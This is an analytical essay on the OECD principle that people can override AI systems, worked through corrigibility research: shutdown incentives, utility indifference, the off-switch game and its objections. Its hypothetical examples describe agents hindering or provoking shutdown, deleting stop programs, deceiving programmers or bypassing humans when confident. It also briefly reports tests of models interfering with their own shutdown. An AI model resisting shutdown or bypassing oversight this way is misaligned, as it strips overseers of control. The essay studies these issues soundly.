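The clause does not mention detecting faults. Arguably, mechanisms that "ensure" people can deal with a misbehaving system must include some monitoring, because people will not intervene unless they have a reason to. The neighbouring principles support this reading better than the clause does. Under Principle 1.5, AI actors should manage risks "on an ongoing basis", and Principle 1.2 lists human oversight as an example of a safeguard. Neither sets a time limit for detecting a fault. A bank that reviews its lending program every quarter is managing risk on an ongoing basis, but it may still learn in March that the program has been turning down good applicants since January.

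The clause calls for systems that people "can" override, though it does not mention systems that resist. Nobody can override a system that has disabled its own switch, so a developer whose agent is able to lock out its supervisors has not met the clause, whether the agent would do so through a bug or because the lockout helps it finish a task. The clause does not call for the agent itself to be corrigible. The developer can put the switch where the agent cannot reach it, or try to build a corrigible agent that leaves the switch alone.

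The clause does less for alignment than for controllability. It applies once a system threatens harm or misbehaves, so it provides a remedy for misalignment but does not require alignment. A company that releases a badly misaligned chatbot complies with Principle 1.4(b) if it can withdraw the chatbot within the hour, although the release would count against the company under paragraph (a), on functioning appropriately.

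### Systems that accept correction

The idea of a corrigible system comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At the least, it should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage
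- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Soares and colleagues accepted that people could stop and modify the AI of 2015. They worried about later systems with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of using it. Such a system would not need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Suppose a company gives an agent the sole goal of paying as many invoices as possible. The agent will pay more invoices if it stays on, so avoiding shutdown serves that goal. The same is true of almost any other goal.

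Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding an agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button can backfire. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to provoke one. In an invented example, the agent's normal work is worth 10 points to it, and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but doing either reduces the value of its normal work to 9 points. The table gives the agent's expected points.

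| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hinder the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is small, the agent does best by keeping people away from the button, and if it is large, by provoking them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth as much as carrying on.

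This balance, known as utility indifference, is fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that an agent might find another use for the shutdown button's physical parts or computing resources. In the example, if that use were worth even 0.1 points, the agent would get 10.1 points for dismantling the button and 10 for leaving it alone.

Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition misses. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a system with no incentive to deceive or to block the button. They also required the agent to shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the request, build only new agents that also obeyed shutdown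 requests, and otherwise do its job. None of the proposals they examined met all of these requirements.

Ten years later the problem was still open, though researchers had new proposals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single running total of reward can satisfy all the criteria across a broad class of situations, and proposes separate, ranked safety values instead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts shutdown, and extends it to agents that create other agents.

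Another group trains agents to have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the drawback of this training using a simple grid game, in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets more coins. The trained agent is as likely to take the short game as the long one, so the more coins the extra time would bring, the more it loses. A company might accept that loss in an agent with access to a power station, but probably not in one that books meeting rooms.

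The OECD clause covers only a small part of this. The word "repaired" in the clause refers to people repairing the AI system, whereas the third item on the list by Soares and colleagues is about a corrigible system helping to repair the off-switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine could have a reason of its own to leave its off switch working, without a special reward for shutting down, if it is trying to do what a person wants and is unsure what that is.

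The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering some action and has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.

The human and the robot score the same points, because the robot's aim is to get the human what she wants. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

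Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by deferring to her. The switch is useful to the robot because her decision gives it information it did not have.

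Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time. She allows the good action 80 percent of the time, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8, and allows the bad one 20 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 3.2, still better than acting or switching off.

The result changes when the robot is confident or certain that the action is good, as the last two rows of the table show.

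| The robot's belief that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain of +10 does better by acting (10) than by deferring to the fallible human (8), because it believes she can only block a good action. Even at 90 percent confidence, when it sees a one in ten chance of a serious mistake, it does slightly better by bypassing her. The human is equally reliable in all three rows, so only the robot's beliefs explain the difference.

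Whether the robot should defer also depends on how good the human's judgement is. In the first row, deferring stops being worthwhile when she errs more than about 43 percent of the time, and the robot should then switch itself off. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, because a random shutdown contains no information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to distinguish a person's decision to turn a machine off from a lightning strike that does the same.

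They do not think that a machine should always defer. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, they argue, it would be irresponsible to put an off-switch within the child's reach. The override clause allows for this because it calls for mechanisms "as appropriate" and does not give every person near a system the right to stop it. They also use a more forgiving model of human error than a flat 20 percent error rate, in which people mostly make mistakes on decisions that matter little.

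Making a robot very unsure does not solve the problem either, because a robot with no idea what people want would leave its off switch alone but be of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should represent the real uncertainty accurately, and expected the trade-off to become harder as machines have more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

The result of the game depends on the robot being uncertain about the right things. Carey worked through an example in which, because of a programming mistake, the robot's formula for the human's wishes has a sign error in 10 percent of cases and counts a disaster as a success. The error matters only half the time, so in 5 percent of cases the robot ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50 points. The average loss is 2.5 points, while the human can gain at most 2.

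Carey then gave the system a hard-wired shutdown that did not depend on its reasoning, and the human again had an expected gain, of 0.9. When he allowed the system to bypass the button, the losses returned. He concluded that the results of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is a good argument for the override clause's approach, since a mechanism outside the system can still work when the system is wrong about what people want.

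People and machines may also know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI assistant that is asked to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

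| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code might crash her computer, and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, which risks a loss of at most 1. The human is therefore better off when the assistant bypasses her in half the cases, even though she is perfectly rational.

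This makes it harder to use deference as a test of safety, because a helpful system may sometimes have a good reason not to ask. Garber and colleagues also found that simple remedies can backfire. Giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a limited amount can each reduce how often deferring is the best policy. A company that wants a person to have the final say may therefore have to accept worse results on average. In the file example the average result is 0.75 points lower, which seems a small loss if the assistant might one day be wrong about what the worst outcome is.

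The original game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. According to Garber and colleagues, earlier work showed that the main results depend on this assumption. If consulting the fallible human in the first example took up 4 points' worth of her time, deferring would be worth −0.8 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. An agent that makes 40 payments a minute would quickly run into this problem.

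*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any kind of human error, and called the original assumptions typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still supports the central lesson. When the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves noted another limit, which is that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

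Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI system might not value learning what people prefer. Even if it did, it might not be certain that it would learn their actual preferences, which would weaken its reason to wait for their decision.

The most basic objection is that the robot in the game is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes giving a machine that aim as a difficult open problem, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human intervention is mere interference to an agent that treats its goal as settled. The game therefore assumes much of what alignment requires in order to produce a system that accepts correction. It still shows that an aligned system has a reason to keep its off-switch, and that people have a reason to want one. A robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted could still not know something she did, such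 as that the bridge ahead had collapsed.

Thorstad is more optimistic about such systems. He compares them to his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares at all about human preferences should become more willing to stop. He says the arguments that shutdown will be difficult need further assumptions, mainly that an agent would care so little about people that it would continue towards a catastrophe despite an emphatic warning. He thinks nobody has properly defended that assumption. He has a point about catastrophes, but an agent that cares about people can still do a company plenty of damage if it is overconfident, like the robot in the 90 percent row.

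Tests have found some current models interfering with their own shutdown, and researchers disagree over whether this shows a lasting tendency to resist or only reflects unclear instructions and a strong focus on the task. The override clause applies in either case, though a simple mechanism is enough if systems rarely resist. If they resist often, the mechanism has to be one they cannot tamper with.

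### What the OECD says about alignment

In the questionnaire behind the OECD's 2024 report to the Council, Adherents ranked alignment among the important policy priorities. The OECD named governance, accountability and privacy as urgent priorities, but not alignment. Governments seem to have considered alignment important but less urgent.

Of the 46 adherent governments and the EU, only 17 answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its risks. The OECD gives no number for the question about priorities. When it reports that "most Adherents" saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks, it apparently means most of the seven. Respondents chose five risks from a prepared list, and three added others, which concerned security, social cohesion, and human rights and democratic processes, but not loss of control. This is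 surprising because the questionnaire was sent out the month after the Bletchley summit, although the general category of "safety" may have covered loss of control for some respondents.

The word "alignment" has another meaning in the same report's discussion of human rights, where the OECD describes governments' efforts at "values-alignment". Its examples include a French policy framework on facial recognition, Korea's ethics guidelines and compulsory impact assessments for Dutch public bodies. These rules apply to the people who build and use AI, and have little to do with whether a system pursues what its makers intended. A facial recognition system that reliably finds every protester in a crowd is aligned with the wishes of the police force that bought it, but it may violate the protesters' rights.

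The adopted Recommendation does not name alignment as a property that AI systems should have. Its definition of an AI system touches on the problem by covering systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down. For example, OpenAI never told GPT-4o to flatter people, but its training pushed it in that direction. The principles do not include a recommendation that AI actors find out what their systems' implicit objectives are. AI actors could do so as part of managing risk under Principle 1.5, and governments could fund research on the subject under Principle 2.1, which mentions "challenging technical issues" without listing any.

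The OECD went further in its later analysis. The 2024 report had mentioned joint work on "AI futures" with the OECD's science committee and its foresight unit. In November 2024, six months after the revision, the OECD published a report on possible future risks and benefits of AI, with contributions from a group of outside experts. Its ten priority risks included harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI systems with people's preferences and values, and it recommended investment in alignment research. The November report is much more explicit about alignment than the Recommendation, but it is analysis and does not commit governments to act.

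The Recommendation does not mention AI agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them because it recognises that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The override clause therefore applies both to an agent that books flights or runs a company's servers and to a program that scores loan applications. It contains no extra requirement for agents, although they have far more opportunities to interfere with the mechanisms meant to stop them.

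### Two readings of the clause

The clause can be read as showing that governments accepted loss of control as a legitimate concern for an international standard. It can also be read as applying ordinary product safety to AI. Manufacturers have long had to be able to repair or recall a dangerous car, and on this reading the clause extends the same expectation to software.

The drafting history favours the first reading. Loss of control is the only reason the OECD gave its Council for proposing the clause, and it pointed to the Bletchley summit. This explains why the OECD proposed the clause, but does not settle what governments agreed to. The Bletchley Declaration already contained a phrase about control and alignment with human intent, and ministers did not use it. The OECD's background note places the clause under "safety concerns", and its blog post on the revision plays down hypothetical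 scenarios. A government that did not see loss of control as a real risk could readily have accepted the clause.

"Undesired behaviour" is the phrase that looks least like product safety, because it covers even harmless overreach such as the payroll agent's, and product safety is normally about danger. But it also covers a printer driver with some AI in it that prints every page twice, a fault that has nothing to do with loss of control and would usually be a matter for the warranty, not a safety regulator. The phrase is broad enough to fit both a product-safety reading and a loss-of-control reading, so it doesn't favour either.

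The readings do differ in how strong a mechanism they require. Suppose an agent manages a company's servers, and the program for stopping it runs on one of those servers. If the clause is about product safety, the company only has to test that the stop program works. If the clause is also about loss of control, the company has to consider whether the agent could delete the program, which it could. A cautious engineer might move the program to a separate machine in either case, because the agent could delete it by accident while clearing disk space. But only the second reading requires the company to consider that the agent might delete the program because it is in the way.

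The wording supports the stricter requirement for systems like this one. Mechanisms must "ensure" that people can override the system, and a stop program that the agent can delete does not ensure this. "As appropriate" keeps the requirement from becoming absurd for a spam filter, which has no means of interfering with anything. The clause is therefore best understood as a product-safety rule that governments adopted partly out of concern about loss of control, and that demands more as systems become more autonomous. The company can still comply by keeping the stop program out of the agent's reach, without finding out whether the agent would have left it alone.
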